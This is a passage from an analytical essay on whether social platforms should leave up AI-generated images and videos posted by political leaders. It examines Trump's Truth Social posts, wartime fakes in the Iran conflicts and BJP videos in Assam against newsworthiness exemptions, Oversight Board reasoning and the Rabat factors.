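The Financial Times called its method conservative, so it probably missed some posts, but it did not explain how it identified AI images. Of the 75 posts it found, 57 came in the first three weeks of May, compared with eight in all of April. Trump had posted more than 2,700 times that year, so AI made up about 3% of his posts, or about 6% of those with images or video. The two 2026 counts do not overlap, and together they imply more than 115 AI posts by July 26. Neither includes Labor Day weekend in September, when Trump and the White House posted an unusually large number of memes, as Boak (2026) reported for the Associated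 Press in *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself*.

PolitiFact also classified 21 of the 36 posts as promoting Trump or his administration, 12 as degrading his opponents and three as supporting his position on an issue. It did not count how many could deceive viewers, so its figures do not show how many fall into each of the four kinds above.

These figures describe what the account posted, not what Trump himself made or chose. The Financial Times could not establish how much of the feed he writes. His executive assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts, some adapted from other accounts. Boak reported that some memes come from supporters and others from government staff. To judge a leader's intent, a platform would therefore first have to find out who made the image and who approved it.

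### Open fantasy and satire

On October 18, 2025, during nationwide "No Kings" protests against his administration, Trump posted a video on Truth Social that showed him wearing a crown, flying a fighter jet and dumping excrement on protesters. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended it two days later, saying the president was "using satire to make a point." The video didn't need an AI label to prevent deception, because viewers were unlikely to mistake it for real footage.

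On May 2, 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Trump's Truth Social account and the official White House account on X both posted an AI image of Trump in papal robes. When a reporter mentioned that some Catholics objected, Trump replied, "They can't take a joke?" He said he had nothing to do with the image and that somebody had made it "in fun."

Trump's opponents have copied the style. In August 2025, the press office of California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, began parodying Trump's posts on X. One image showed Newsom's face on Mount Rushmore. Trump posted an image of his own face on the monument in June 2026, and his supporters saw it as playful symbolism, according to Kurdistan24's *How Trump Made Artificial Intelligence a Central Part of His Political Playbook* (2026). Other leaders have used AI images to flatter Trump. On October 9, 2025, Israeli Prime Minister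 Benjamin Netanyahu's X account posted an image of Trump wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal. Trump shared it three days later on Truth Social, where it received more than 6,000 reposts and 31,000 likes.

In September 2025, the Bihar branch of India's opposition Congress party posted an AI video on X in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother appeared to him in a dream and scolded him about his politics. Modi's party said the video insulted her memory. A week later, the Patna High Court ordered its removal, even though it was plainly fictional.

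A fantasy video that deceives nobody can still break other platform rules. In February 2026, Trump posted a video of claims about fraud in the 2020 election that ended with a racist clip of Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. He later deleted it and said that he "didn't see the whole thing," but refused to apologize. On a platform such as Facebook or X, the clip could have broken the rules on hateful conduct and raised the question of a newsworthiness exemption.

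Trump also deleted an image he posted in April 2026 that showed him as a white-robed healer resembling Jesus, after some allies on the religious right objected. He said it was supposed to show him as a doctor. Egypt Independent reported that a version of the image had appeared in February on the account of Nick Adams, an influencer with a State Department title, so Trump's staff may have found the image online rather than made it.

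War makes it harder to tell whether an image is a fantasy or a false report. At 5:20 p.m. on May 9, 2026, Trump posted an image of himself on a ship's deck, looking through binoculars at burning warships. Within 16 minutes he had also posted a picture of Iran's navy at the bottom of the sea and a caricature of the governor of Illinois surrounded by fast food. Those pictures suggested that the warship image was propaganda too. But the United States had been at war with Iran since February, and someone who saw only the warship image would have had less reason to think so.

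### Promotion of disputed policies

On February 4, 2025, Trump proposed that the United States take over the Gaza Strip and that its Palestinian residents live elsewhere. On February 25, he posted an AI video on Truth Social that showed Gaza as a beach resort called "Trump Gaza," with money falling from the sky and his name in gold on high-rise buildings. The video also showed a golden statue of him, which the Associated Press later described in *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him. We keep clicking*, published by AM 920 The Answer.

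Solo Avital, a Los Angeles filmmaker who helped make the AI-generated video of Gaza as a resort, said he had intended it as satire and had not expected Trump to post it. Trump's post changed its meaning because he had the power to pursue the plan it depicted. The dispute was about what the video left out, including where Gaza's residents would go and whether they would consent, rather than about whether the resort existed.

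A rule against deceptive media would do little about such a post, because the statue and the falling money make the video obviously unreal. A platform that removed it as misleading would have to judge Trump's plan itself. The video also showed the public some of what Trump found attractive in the plan, which was a reason to keep it available.

Some promotional images contain a threat. On September 6, 2025, Trump posted a parody of the Vietnam War film *Apocalypse Now* titled "Chipocalypse Now" and wrote in the caption that Chicago was "about to find out why it's called the Department of WAR." Two days later, the Department of Homeland Security announced a large immigration enforcement operation in the city, so residents had good reason to take the caption seriously despite the absurd picture. In January 2026, Trump posted an image of himself planting an American flag in Greenland, a Danish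 territory that he had said the United States should acquire.

Parties also use AI to depict what they say will happen if their opponents win. In September 2025 the Assam branch of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party posted a video on X of an "Assam without BJP," in which people in Muslim dress took over public places. Petitioners asked India's Supreme Court to order X to remove it. Like the Gaza video, it showed an imagined future, but it presented a religious minority as the danger. A platform would mainly have to decide whether the video broke its rules on hate speech. Labeling it as AI-generated would not resolve that, since viewers already knew that the scenes had not happened.

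### Altered records of real events

On January 22, 2026, federal officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House then posted a version on X that had been altered to show Levy Armstrong crying. The Associated Press article *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) described the altered picture as realistic, unlike the administration's earlier cartoons.

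The White House did not apologize. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote on X that the "memes will continue," a phrase the White House account had already used in July 2025. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to present it as a joke, but that its purpose was "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's posts, said people who spend a lot of time online would recognize a meme at once, but acknowledged that their grandparents might not, because the picture looked real.

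Noem's post made the alteration easy to prove, since anyone could compare the two pictures. Without her post, Levy Armstrong would have had to dispute an official image of her arrest. The altered picture also misrepresented a private citizen in government custody, so its harm was more specific than that of a cartoon about a political rival. X's rules allowed it to label the picture as manipulated media and leave it up without using its public-interest exception.

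On June 23, 2025, during its 12-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted a video on X that showed the prison's gates blowing apart but was probably not real footage. His caption, "¡Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"), is a slogan of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. The video reached social media within an hour of the strike, and the BBC and Sky News also shared it.

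Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, concluded that the clip was probably made with AI. Both work for WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video as evidence. The clip contained still images of the gates that appeared in a 2021 article, and specialists in the group's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force also concluded that it was probably made with AI. Alimardani and Gregory do not identify who made the clip or establish whether Sa'ar knew it was fake, and they do not report that X labeled or removed it.

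The clip showed a precise hit on the gates, but the bombing killed residents and commuters near the prison, hurt relatives who were visiting or posting bail, and killed or seriously injured prisoners. Advocates reported that survivors were moved to harsher conditions. A fact-checker who asked only whether Israel had bombed Evin would have confirmed the claim in Sa'ar's post, but the footage misled viewers about how precise the strike was and whom it hurt.

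Many Iranians could not easily check such claims. Their government had cut off most internet access by June 18, and some connections returned only on June 21. State news played down the damage from Israeli bombing, while Israeli messages after the blackout emphasized precision strikes. One Tehran resident told WITNESS that Israel had "nothing to do with us," although Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet and her family in his neighborhood days earlier.

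On June 15, 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video that appeared to show Israel bombing Borhan Street in Tehran, with a ruined six-story building and damaged cars. Investigators confirmed the strike and its civilian victims, but experts disagreed about whether the video was authentic. Some of the detection tools used by the Rapid Response Force found signs of AI in the footage, and its experts noticed physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no conclusive sign of fakery. Removing the video as synthetic might have suppressed authentic evidence of an attack on civilians.

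### False reports of events

The Kharg Island post followed a real American attack. On August 30, 2026, US forces struck two launchers on Larak, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz. These were the first known US strikes since late July. A US official said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had been preparing to launch sea mines. Iran's Tasnim news agency reported three deaths. Iran responded by firing missiles at two US bases in Jordan.

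Hours later, Trump posted his claim about Kharg, which lies about 660 kilometers west of Larak and handled 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war. The full caption was "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT." According to NDTV's *Trump's New 'AI' Attack On Kharg After US Bombs Iran's Larak Island*, Trump shared two AI-generated videos showing explosions at an oil storage tank and a tanker while an aircraft hovered above. In the caption, Trump did not disclose the use of AI or describe the scene as a threat of future action.

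The claim was plausible. Fortune (2026) had reported a US strike on Kharg in March, and Trump had announced the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites on Truth Social in June 2025. He also used the account to give orders to his government. Media Matters noted that in September 2025 he posted that he was directing the defense secretary to send troops to Portland, Oregon. People who followed the account for official announcements could not safely dismiss the Kharg post as another meme.

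Reuters could not tell at first whether Trump's Truth Social post about Kharg Island was a threat or a report of an attack in progress, according to its dispatch in ThePrint, an Indian news site. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately answer its questions. Reuters then checked the post's video with detection software and found that it was most likely synthetic. Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) got similar results from three other detection tools and noted that a person in the video seemed strangely calm. Later on August 31, Reuters' *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire* (Hafezi and Lawder, 2026) reported that "no such attack took place."

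Vice President JD Vance, explaining the post for the administration, said that Trump does not announce military action on social media and was "sending a message to the Iranians." Vance implied that the US had not hit Kharg but did not directly deny it, and he treated the false report as a warning. His explanation was also hard to reconcile with Trump's announcement of the 2025 strikes.

Hamid Bovard, Iran's deputy oil minister and head of the National Iranian Oil Company, called Trump's posts "laughable" and said that work on Kharg Island had not stopped "even for a moment," according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says Kharg oil hub remains operational after Trump AI video* (2026). He also said workers were still repairing damage from earlier attacks, WNYC's *Attacks flare between the U.S. and Iran after a monthlong pause* reported. Iran had an interest in making the terminal seem secure, but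 Reuters also found no attack.

Oil prices rose, but nobody has shown that the video caused the increase. Reuters' *Oil jumps more than 2% after US attack on Iran's Larak island* (2026) reported Brent crude, the international benchmark, up $2.51 at $90.61 a barrel at 02:41 GMT on August 31. By 09:03 GMT it was up $3.15, or 3.58%, at $91.25, according to AsiaOne's *Oil rises over 3% as US, Iran resume military attacks* (2026). Both reports linked the rise to the renewed fighting. Prices were still climbing after Reuters cast doubt on the video, which suggests that traders were mainly reacting to real attacks, though the post may have had a small effect.

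In September 2025, Trump's account also shared a fake Fox News segment about his government's plans, in which he promoted "medbeds," nonexistent beds that believers in a conspiracy theory say cure diseases. He later deleted it. Asked what Trump had meant to communicate, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he liked to share memes and videos he saw other people post. She did not say that medbeds do not exist. A sick person who believed the segment might have waited for the treatment, so a platform could have considered the post under its rules on health misinformation as well as those on AI.

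Some AI-generated posts misrepresent a person's views. On September 7, 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt* (2026) confirmed that Trump's account had posted an AI image of the actor, one of his best-known critics, in a pro-Trump shirt. Unlike the superhero images, it showed an ordinary scene, and viewers would have needed to know De Niro's politics to recognize the joke.

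During the June 2025 war, Iranian state television broadcast AI-generated images of Israeli F-35 fighter jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. In the 2026 war, AI videos in the style of Lego films drew millions of views by mocking Trump and exaggerating Iran's military power. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* traced some of them to groups sympathetic to the Iranian government and others to individuals. A rule that applied only to official accounts would not cover these videos, though their message served the government's interests.

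The same technology gives leaders a way to dismiss inconvenient footage. On September 1, 2025, someone posted a video that seemed to show a person throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official told Time that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance, but Trump told reporters the next day that it was AI, then said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." This was an unusually open description of the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fabricated. It can also affect evidence of deaths, as when people called an authentic photograph of graves in the Iranian city of Minab fake.

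### How copies reach other platforms

Trump had 12.6 million followers on Truth Social in May 2026, but many people see his posts elsewhere. The White House sometimes publishes the same material on X, where its account had 2.9 million followers in October 2025. It did so with the papal image, the Jeffries video and Trump's pictures of destroyed Iranian targets.

Critics also spread the posts. On August 30, 2026, the journalist Aaron Rupar (@atrupar) shared a video of the Kharg post on X and called it "AI slop," so his followers saw a warning alongside Trump's claim. News headlines did not always include such a warning. The Korea Times' *Trump says Iran's Kharg is being 'blown to smithereens'* (2026) noted in its headline that Trump had given no details, but mentioned only in the article that the clip was AI-generated.

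Just under a quarter of Trump's Truth Social posts in the first four months of 2026 were reshares from other social media, including screenshots from X and videos from TikTok, according to an NPR analysis in Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026). Many came from amateurs or were made with AI. An anonymous user's video can therefore gain the president's authority when he reshares it, then return to X or TikTok as news about him.

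Each copy of the Kharg video falls under the rules of the platform that hosts it, so Truth Social's decision to leave the video up did not bind any other company. On X, the White House could qualify for the public-interest exception if it posted the clip and the post broke a rule. Rupar could not qualify because he does not hold or seek public office, but he was unlikely to need an exception since he identified the video as AI. A supporter who posted the clip as real could not rely on the exception or on having labeled the video, so X could give more protection to a government's deceptive copy than to an ordinary user's.

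The platforms' rules on manipulated media differ, so the Kharg clip would probably stay up on Facebook and Instagram but could come down on TikTok if someone presented it as real. A creator who showed the footage to debunk it could seek a public-interest exception on TikTok or YouTube, and would have a better chance on YouTube if the video itself explained that the attack was false.

Platform rules do not apply to television broadcasts, where editors decide what to show, subject to any broadcasting law. The rules apply again when the station uploads its report to a platform. If the station has already presented the footage as authentic, as could easily happen with a clip like the one from Evin, users and moderators have less reason to doubt it.

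Copying can also remove the information a platform needs to recognize synthetic media. A screenshot or screen recording normally lacks the original's C2PA data, so TikTok could not use that data to label the copy automatically. Deleting the original does not delete the copies. Trump could remove the "medbed" video from his own account, but other platforms would each have to find and assess any copies their users had posted.

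## The case for keeping leaders' posts up

Defenders of newsworthiness exemptions mostly appeal to what voters need. On January 7, 2021, the day after the Capitol riot, Jameel Jaffer said that platforms owe it to the public to have a "heavy bias" toward leaving leaders' speech up. He was speaking for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the free-speech center he directs at Columbia University. In the same statement, he defended platforms' right to suspend a leader who persistently incites violence.

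The argument has four steps. Citizens judge leaders partly by what they say. Removing a post hides evidence citizens need. Private companies lack the standing to decide what an elected leader may show. The press, political opponents, courts and elections can deal with a bad post. Someone can accept the first two steps and reject the others, so each needs its own support.

### The right to know

Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the UK, said in his 2019 speech that voters in open democracies rightly expect to judge politicians' statements for themselves. Zuckerberg made a similar case the next month at Georgetown University, in a speech Facebook published as *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019). He wanted people to see "primary source speech" from political figures. If a newspaper reports that a minister insulted migrants in a post, readers have to trust that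 summary unless they can read the post and decide whether the summary is fair.

Removal takes this evidence out of view. Twitter argued in 2018 that it would also hamper discussion of leaders' words and actions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023), which filed more than 400 legal actions against Trump, said some of his most offensive posts became "critical evidence" in lawsuits against him and his administration. It did not claim that removing the posts would have lost those cases, and lawyers can use a saved copy if someone makes one before the post is removed.

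Leaders sometimes want their own posts taken down. Trump deleted the "medbed" segment and the video that ended with a racist clip of the Obamas. A platform that removes such a post may spare the leader some embarrassment.

### Why a company should not decide

Clegg compared Facebook to the staff of a tennis court, who paint the lines and set the net but don't pick up a racket. He said society would not accept a private company as a "self-appointed referee for everything that politicians say." Public opinion in the United States is less clear. Pew Research Center reported in August 2025 that 60% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, compared with 51% who wanted the government to do so. Pew asked about false information in general, so some of the 60% might still object to a company removing a president's posts.

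John Samples, a vice president of the libertarian Cato Institute, defended Facebook's decision to leave up the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi. In Techdirt's *Shallow Fakes* (2019), he argued that officials cannot be trusted to separate truth from lies, because they tend to see criticism of themselves as lies. A company that took on that job would end up fighting powerful politicians or obeying them. But Twitter faced this kind of pressure in India for labeling a tweet, so a company can face such disputes even if it removes nothing.

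Companies also make mistakes with political speech. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for wrongly acting against the Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections, and for enforcing its fraud rules too strictly against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for reelection. These errors are a reason to distrust Meta's judgment, but a newsworthiness exemption would not have prevented them, since it covers only posts that break the rules. The Board asked why Meta had not put the "No Kings" accounts under cross-check or sent Lula's case to expert reviewers. It also faulted Meta for enforcing its rules too little during elections.

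Some people who think companies lack the standing to decide want lawmakers to decide instead. After Twitter and Facebook locked Trump out in January 2021, German Chancellor Angela Merkel called the complete closure of an elected president's account "problematic," as Jennen and Nussbaum (2021) reported. She thought lawmakers should set the rules for free speech. Her position is an argument against corporate discretion, but not necessarily for leaving posts up, since a legislature could require platforms to remove them. Clegg also called for new internet regulation in his speech.

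### What can answer a bad post

Clegg said journalists, satirists, talk show hosts and rival campaigns already analyze and rebut what politicians say. Samples pointed out that people exposed the Pelosi video as a distortion almost immediately. He admitted that many viewers ignore corrections or look only for information that confirms their prejudices, but he thought letting ambitious politicians decide what was true would be worse.

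This part of the argument depends heavily on the country. Clegg was describing "a mature democracy with a free press," but Facebook's exemption also applied elsewhere. Cambodians, for example, could not rely on the press or an election to correct Hun Sen.

Jaffer's limit is more precise than a general exception for harmful speech. He said incitement to violence causes harm that more speech cannot counter and a future election cannot undo. Critics can rebut a prime minister's false claim about unemployment, and voters can respond at the next election, but a call to attack a polling station that afternoon could lead to violence before either happens.

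### When the leader's evidence is fabricated

A fabricated image or video can be good evidence about the leader who posted it, even if it is worthless as evidence of what it depicts. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong did not show how she behaved during her arrest, but it showed that the White House was willing to publish a false picture of a woman in federal custody. If X had removed the picture, people would have had more trouble comparing it with the original and asking the White House to explain the change.

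Reporters have already learned something about how Trump wanted people to see him from AI posts showing events that never happened. Boak contrasted the triumphant president in Trump's memes with the real one, who was struggling with inflation, Iran and manufacturing. Tuquero described an account that portrayed Trump as a king and a hero and his opponents as criminals and drunkards.

This argument has two limits. A post is weaker evidence about a president if an aide chose it, and outsiders often cannot tell who did, though it is still evidence about how the president's office communicates. More seriously, viewers learn that a leader published a fake only if they know it is fake. Someone who believed the Kharg Island video was misled about the war and learned nothing about Trump's use of AI. The argument therefore supports keeping a fabricated post available if viewers are also told that it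 is fabricated.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain applied a similar condition to an edited video in 2020. Trump had tweeted footage in which Pelosi seemed to rip up his State of the Union address repeatedly as he honored his guests, though she tore it only after he had finished (Lerman, 2020, *Video of Pelosi tearing up Trump speech brings renewed attention to ‘cheapfakes’*). Her office asked Twitter and Facebook to remove the video, and both refused. Zittrain agreed with them in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Speaker, the President, and the Case of (the) Ripped Up Speech* (2020). He called the video political expression, meant to show that by tearing up the speech, Pelosi had torn up every topic in it. He thought free-speech values protected this, "at least if people aren't mistakenly thinking it is real."

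### Satire, advocacy and the critics of leaders

Political speech is often about things that have not happened. The "Trump Gaza" and "Assam without BJP" videos showed imagined futures, as an election poster can without AI. If a platform removed every invented scene, it would remove much ordinary campaigning. To remove only the misleading ones, it would have to judge the policies themselves.

Even the line between a fake and a quotation can be unclear. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) described a video in which Senate Republicans' campaign committee made an AI version of Chuck Schumer say "every day gets better" for Democrats during a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words, but the footage was fake. Only a tiny watermark disclosed this, so viewers could mistake the video for a real recording of him saying them.

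People who mock leaders use the same AI tools as the leaders and are subject to the same rules. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan," published a video in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, seemed to call herself the "ultimate diversity hire." He called it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vowed to outlaw such material. According to CalMatters (2025), Newsom signed two bills on AI-generated political videos within weeks, and Kohls sued. Defenders of political speech can cite this quick response as a reason not to let officials decide which parodies are acceptable. But Musk's audience may not have known that the video was meant as a parody.

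The social network Bluesky made the opposite mistake in 2025, when it removed an obvious parody. Someone had put an AI-generated video of Trump sucking Musk's toes on television screens at the Washington headquarters of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, under the words "LONG LIVE THE REAL KING." According to 404 Media's *AI Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes Blasted on Government Office TVs*, the video played for about five minutes while staff tried to turn it off. A government employee gave a recording to the independent journalist Marisa Kabas, whose Bluesky post of it went viral.

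Bluesky's moderators deleted Kabas's post as "non-consensual explicit material." She appealed, arguing that she was reporting on a protest inside a government building and that removing the video would bury the story. 404 Media's *Bluesky Deletes AI Protest Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes* reported that other users' copies had also been removed. After the article appeared, Bluesky restored Kabas's post, explaining that moderators had applied its rule on non-consensual AI content strictly and then reconsidered the "newsworthy context."

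The rule is needed because people use AI to make sexual images of women and children who have no public role. Trump and Musk had not consented either, so the moderators applied the rule correctly as written. They needed an exception to consider whom the video mocked, where it had played and why Kabas posted it. Meta's newsworthiness allowance could cover a similar post, but X's exception for officials and candidates could not. The case therefore supports an exemption for newsworthy content, but not one reserved for leaders.

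### Would news reports be enough?

As the Oversight Board noted in the Hun Sen case, journalists can tell the public what a leader posted without a platform hosting the original. In very rare cases, X may make an exception even for a violent post if the post is the only source of the information.

The best reply is that reporters need the original too. They use it to check when the post appeared, what the caption said and whether the leader has since changed it. They also need to show it to readers, and Kabas's case shows that moderators removing a video may also remove reporting on it. A platform could meet much of this need by exempting news reports from removal and keeping removed posts in a public archive. Without these measures, removing a post makes the public more dependent on whoever happened to take a screenshot.

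The claim that removing a leader's post hides information is strongest where the government has silenced the press, because the platform may hold the only copy. But few people there can safely rebut the post, which weakens Clegg's case for relying on public scrutiny. Scrutiny works best in countries with a free press, where many outlets will report a president's post and the platform's copy adds less.

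### Preserving a post without recommending it

A right to see a leader's post does not require a platform to put it in millions of feeds. Many who favor keeping the posts up accept this, including Twitter, which limited the reach of exempted tweets in 2019. In a 2023 statement, Katie Fallow, senior counsel at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said Meta should label Trump's posts or limit their reach where feasible, and remove them only as a last resort.

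In a 2021 comment to the Oversight Board, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued for a "heavy presumption" in favor of political speech but said that Facebook's design choices deserved the most scrutiny, because they determined how far and how fast speech spread. This view does not fit Clegg's comparison of Facebook to a tennis court, since a company that chooses which posts to recommend is already influencing the debate.

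Opponents of limiting a post's reach can reply that this also lets platforms choose which leaders people hear. Voters won't look for a post they have never heard of, and a hidden penalty is harder to contest than a removal. These are good reasons to require platforms to disclose such limits and apply them consistently, but they don't show that leaders are entitled to have their posts recommended. A platform could rank a post without regard to its author's office.

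### False reports while people believe them

The right-to-know argument is weakest for a false report of an attack. In the first hours, such a report leaves the people it deceives less informed than they would have been without it. They may flee, sell shares or call for retaliation before anyone can correct it, and a later election cannot reverse what they did.

Defenders can answer that the platform may not know the truth during those hours either. Even Reuters could not tell at first what Trump's Kharg post meant, and he had used the same account to announce real strikes. A moderator who removed every unconfirmed strike announcement could have hidden an accurate one from people in danger. Removing the Kharg post also would not have told anyone whether the attack was real, and rumors could have spread in its place.

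This answer justifies caution while the facts are uncertain, but it does not justify leaving the clip unmarked once the company knows it is false. Some defenders make this distinction in their own rules. X says the public may have a strong interest in knowing that an official posted false voting instructions, yet it is "very unlikely" to leave them up because of the harm to people they mislead. Zuckerberg likewise made exceptions for voter suppression and imminent harm, even when a politician was speaking. A convincing false report of a bombing could meet the same standard if people were likely to act on it.

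### A presumption for leaders or a high threshold for everyone

People who want leaders' posts to stay up favor different rules. Clegg's 2019 policy was a presumptive exemption. Twitter came close to this in October 2019, when it said it would "err on the side of leaving the content up" if a world leader's tweet broke a rule but had a clear public interest. However, it also listed violations it would act on for any account.

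Others want a high threshold for removing political speech, whoever posts it. The ACLU asked the largest platforms to allow a wide range of such speech, even when it offends. Its main concern with Trump was the loss of his whole account. In a statement quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a US law blog, it said that if he broke the rules again, Twitter should first use lesser penalties, such as removing the post. ARTICLE 19, an international free-expression organization, told the Oversight Board that a newsworthiness test should focus on the speech rather than the speaker, and noted that Meta's revised rule did so.

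Jaffer's January 2021 statement was about leaders' speech, but his institute's comment to the Board asked for a presumption in favor of political speech in general.

If a minister and an opposition activist post the same AI video insulting a religious minority, a presumptive exemption may keep the minister's copy up while the activist's comes down. A high threshold for everyone would have the platform start from the same standard for both. The argument that a leader's fabrication is news does give the platform some reason to treat the posts differently, because the video reveals more about the government when a minister posts it. But the platform can weigh that case by case without presuming that everything a minister posts is newsworthy.

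## The case for holding leaders to the same rules or stricter ones

People who oppose leniency for leaders make two different claims. The equality claim is that platforms should treat leaders like anyone else, so a platform that would remove a shopkeeper's post should remove the same post from a president. The stricter claim is that platforms should hold leaders to a higher standard, because people pay attention to leaders and believe them, and some leaders control soldiers and police.

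The argument for stricter treatment has two versions. The milder one applies the same rule to everyone but counts the speaker's power as evidence of how dangerous a post is, while the stronger one sets a tougher rule for leaders. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, took the milder position in a 2019 UN report on hate speech. He wrote that "by default public figures should abide by the same rules as all users," though context might justify an exception for political speech. He added that incitement is "almost certainly more harmful when uttered by leaders," and that platforms should take this into account.

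*Facebook's Ban on Trump Should Be Permanent*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that leaders should face stricter rules than other users because a president's words are more likely to lead to incitement.

### The three-part test

Both claims draw on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on free expression. It lets a government restrict speech only if the restriction passes three tests:

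- **Legality:** the rule is clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and it does not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves a purpose on the treaty's closed list, such as public order or the rights of others.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** no less intrusive measure would work, and the benefit outweighs the harm to expression.

The treaty binds states, not companies. But Meta has committed to UN principles on business and human rights, and the Oversight Board uses the three-part test to judge Meta's decisions.

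The legality test counts against secret exemptions for leaders as much as against arbitrary bans, because users cannot know what a rule forbids if a company makes exceptions by unpublished criteria. Proportionality, however, often favors measures milder than removal. Kaye listed more than a dozen, including labels, limits on sharing, temporary restrictions during a review, and stopping a user from earning money from a post.

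### The Oversight Board's reasoning on influential users

When Facebook referred Trump's suspension to the Oversight Board in 2021, it also asked how to treat political leaders in general. The Board replied in *Former President Trump's suspension* that a firm line between leaders and other influential users was not always useful. It reasoned that a celebrity with a huge audience can also cause serious harm, so Facebook should look at how much influence a user has over others.

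The Board wanted the same rules for everyone, but said a head of state's post may be more dangerous for two reasons. People trust the office, so they are more likely to believe what a leader says. Followers may also expect to go unpunished because the person encouraging them runs the government. The second reason applies to few celebrities, even those with large audiences.

The Board said that politicians have no greater right to free expression than anyone else, but that restricting them can harm other people's right to hear them. Facebook should therefore weigh what the audience would lose, without treating leniency as a privilege of office. When a post makes imminent harm likely, preventing the harm comes before newsworthiness. The Board also told Facebook to judge a post by how people were likely to understand it, so that a token call for peace could not excuse an incendiary message.

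The statement submitted on Trump's behalf instead asked the Board to defer to the legal principles of the country the leader governs or governed, with exceptions for countries that lack, for example, the rule of law. Facebook would then have had to decide which governments deserved deference, a more political judgment than whether a post was dangerous.

An essay in Time described the Board's approach as a "thumb on the scales" against the most powerful users. That fairly describes the outcome, since the same words could bring a penalty for a president but not for an obscure user, though the same rule would apply to both.

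In *Facebook's power under scrutiny as Trump ban upheld*, international lawyer Kate Jones (2021) called the Board's ruling strong from a human rights perspective and argued that Facebook should answer for what it amplifies as well as what it removes. The Board had asked whether Facebook's design had boosted Trump's posts after the election. Facebook declined to answer, so the Board could not easily judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, would have been enough.

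### The Rabat factors, applied to a video from Assam

The Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action to assess how dangerous Trump's posts were. Experts adopted the plan in Morocco in October 2012 after a series of UN workshops. The English text is in an annex to a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas para los Derechos* (2013). The experts wrote the factors to help courts decide when advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred is serious enough to be a crime. They also said that political leaders should avoid messages of intolerance and have a "crucial role" in speaking out against them.

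A video from India shows how the factors apply. On February 7, 2026, the Assam branch of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted an 18-second clip on X captioned "Point blank shot." According to Alt News' *All charades dropped*, the clip combined what looked like real footage of Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, handling an air rifle with AI-generated images of two men in skullcaps being shot.

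The first factor, the social and political context in which people saw the post, strongly suggests danger. Assam was about to hold a state election. On January 27 Sarma had urged people to "give the Miya trouble," using a term for Bengali-speaking Muslims, and said that only suffering would make them leave. He later said he had meant illegal immigrants. In 2025 his cabinet had approved gun licenses for "indigenous people" in areas with a Muslim majority.

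The second is the speaker's standing with the audience. The account belonged to the party that governed the state, and the clip showed the head of the state's government firing the gun. Viewers could reasonably take it as a message from people in power, even though it did not come from a government account and Sarma said he knew nothing about any video.

Intent is harder to establish. Under the Rabat test, negligence and recklessness are not enough for a crime. Someone deliberately combined the footage with slogans that included "No mercy" and "There is no forgiveness to Bangladeshis," as Scroll.in reported. That suggests an intention to promote hostility, but it doesn't show who approved the clip or whether they wanted violence. The Oversight Board also could not determine Trump's intentions, so it relied on what he "likely knew or should have known," a lower standard than the Rabat experts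 set for criminal cases.

The fourth factor, content and form, is clearer. The clip presented the killing of people marked as Muslim as heroic and made no argument about immigration policy. Another AI image showed Sarma as the hero of a Western. One of the targets was Gaurav Gogoi, a leader of the opposition Congress party who has said he is Hindu, according to Bellingcat's *How India's Ruling Party Is Using AI to Boost Hate Speech*. The clip could also intimidate a political rival.

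The fifth is extent, which covers the size of the audience and how often people repeat the message. The clip drew more than a million views and thousands of reshares before it disappeared. It was also part of a larger campaign. The Quint described a report that identified 158 AI-generated posts in Assam and found that such material often reached WhatsApp groups, where researchers could no longer trace it.

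The last factor is the likelihood of harm, including how soon it could follow. A court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would cause action against the target group, even if nobody has acted yet. The clip did not tell viewers to attack at a particular place or time, and none of these reports linked an attack to it. In April, unidentified assailants threw stones at a newspaper's office after Sarma made remarks about the paper, according to CPJ's *Office of Indian newspaper attacked after alleged threat by Assam chief minister* (2026). That attack makes the risk more plausible, but it was a separate event that a moderator in February could not have known about.

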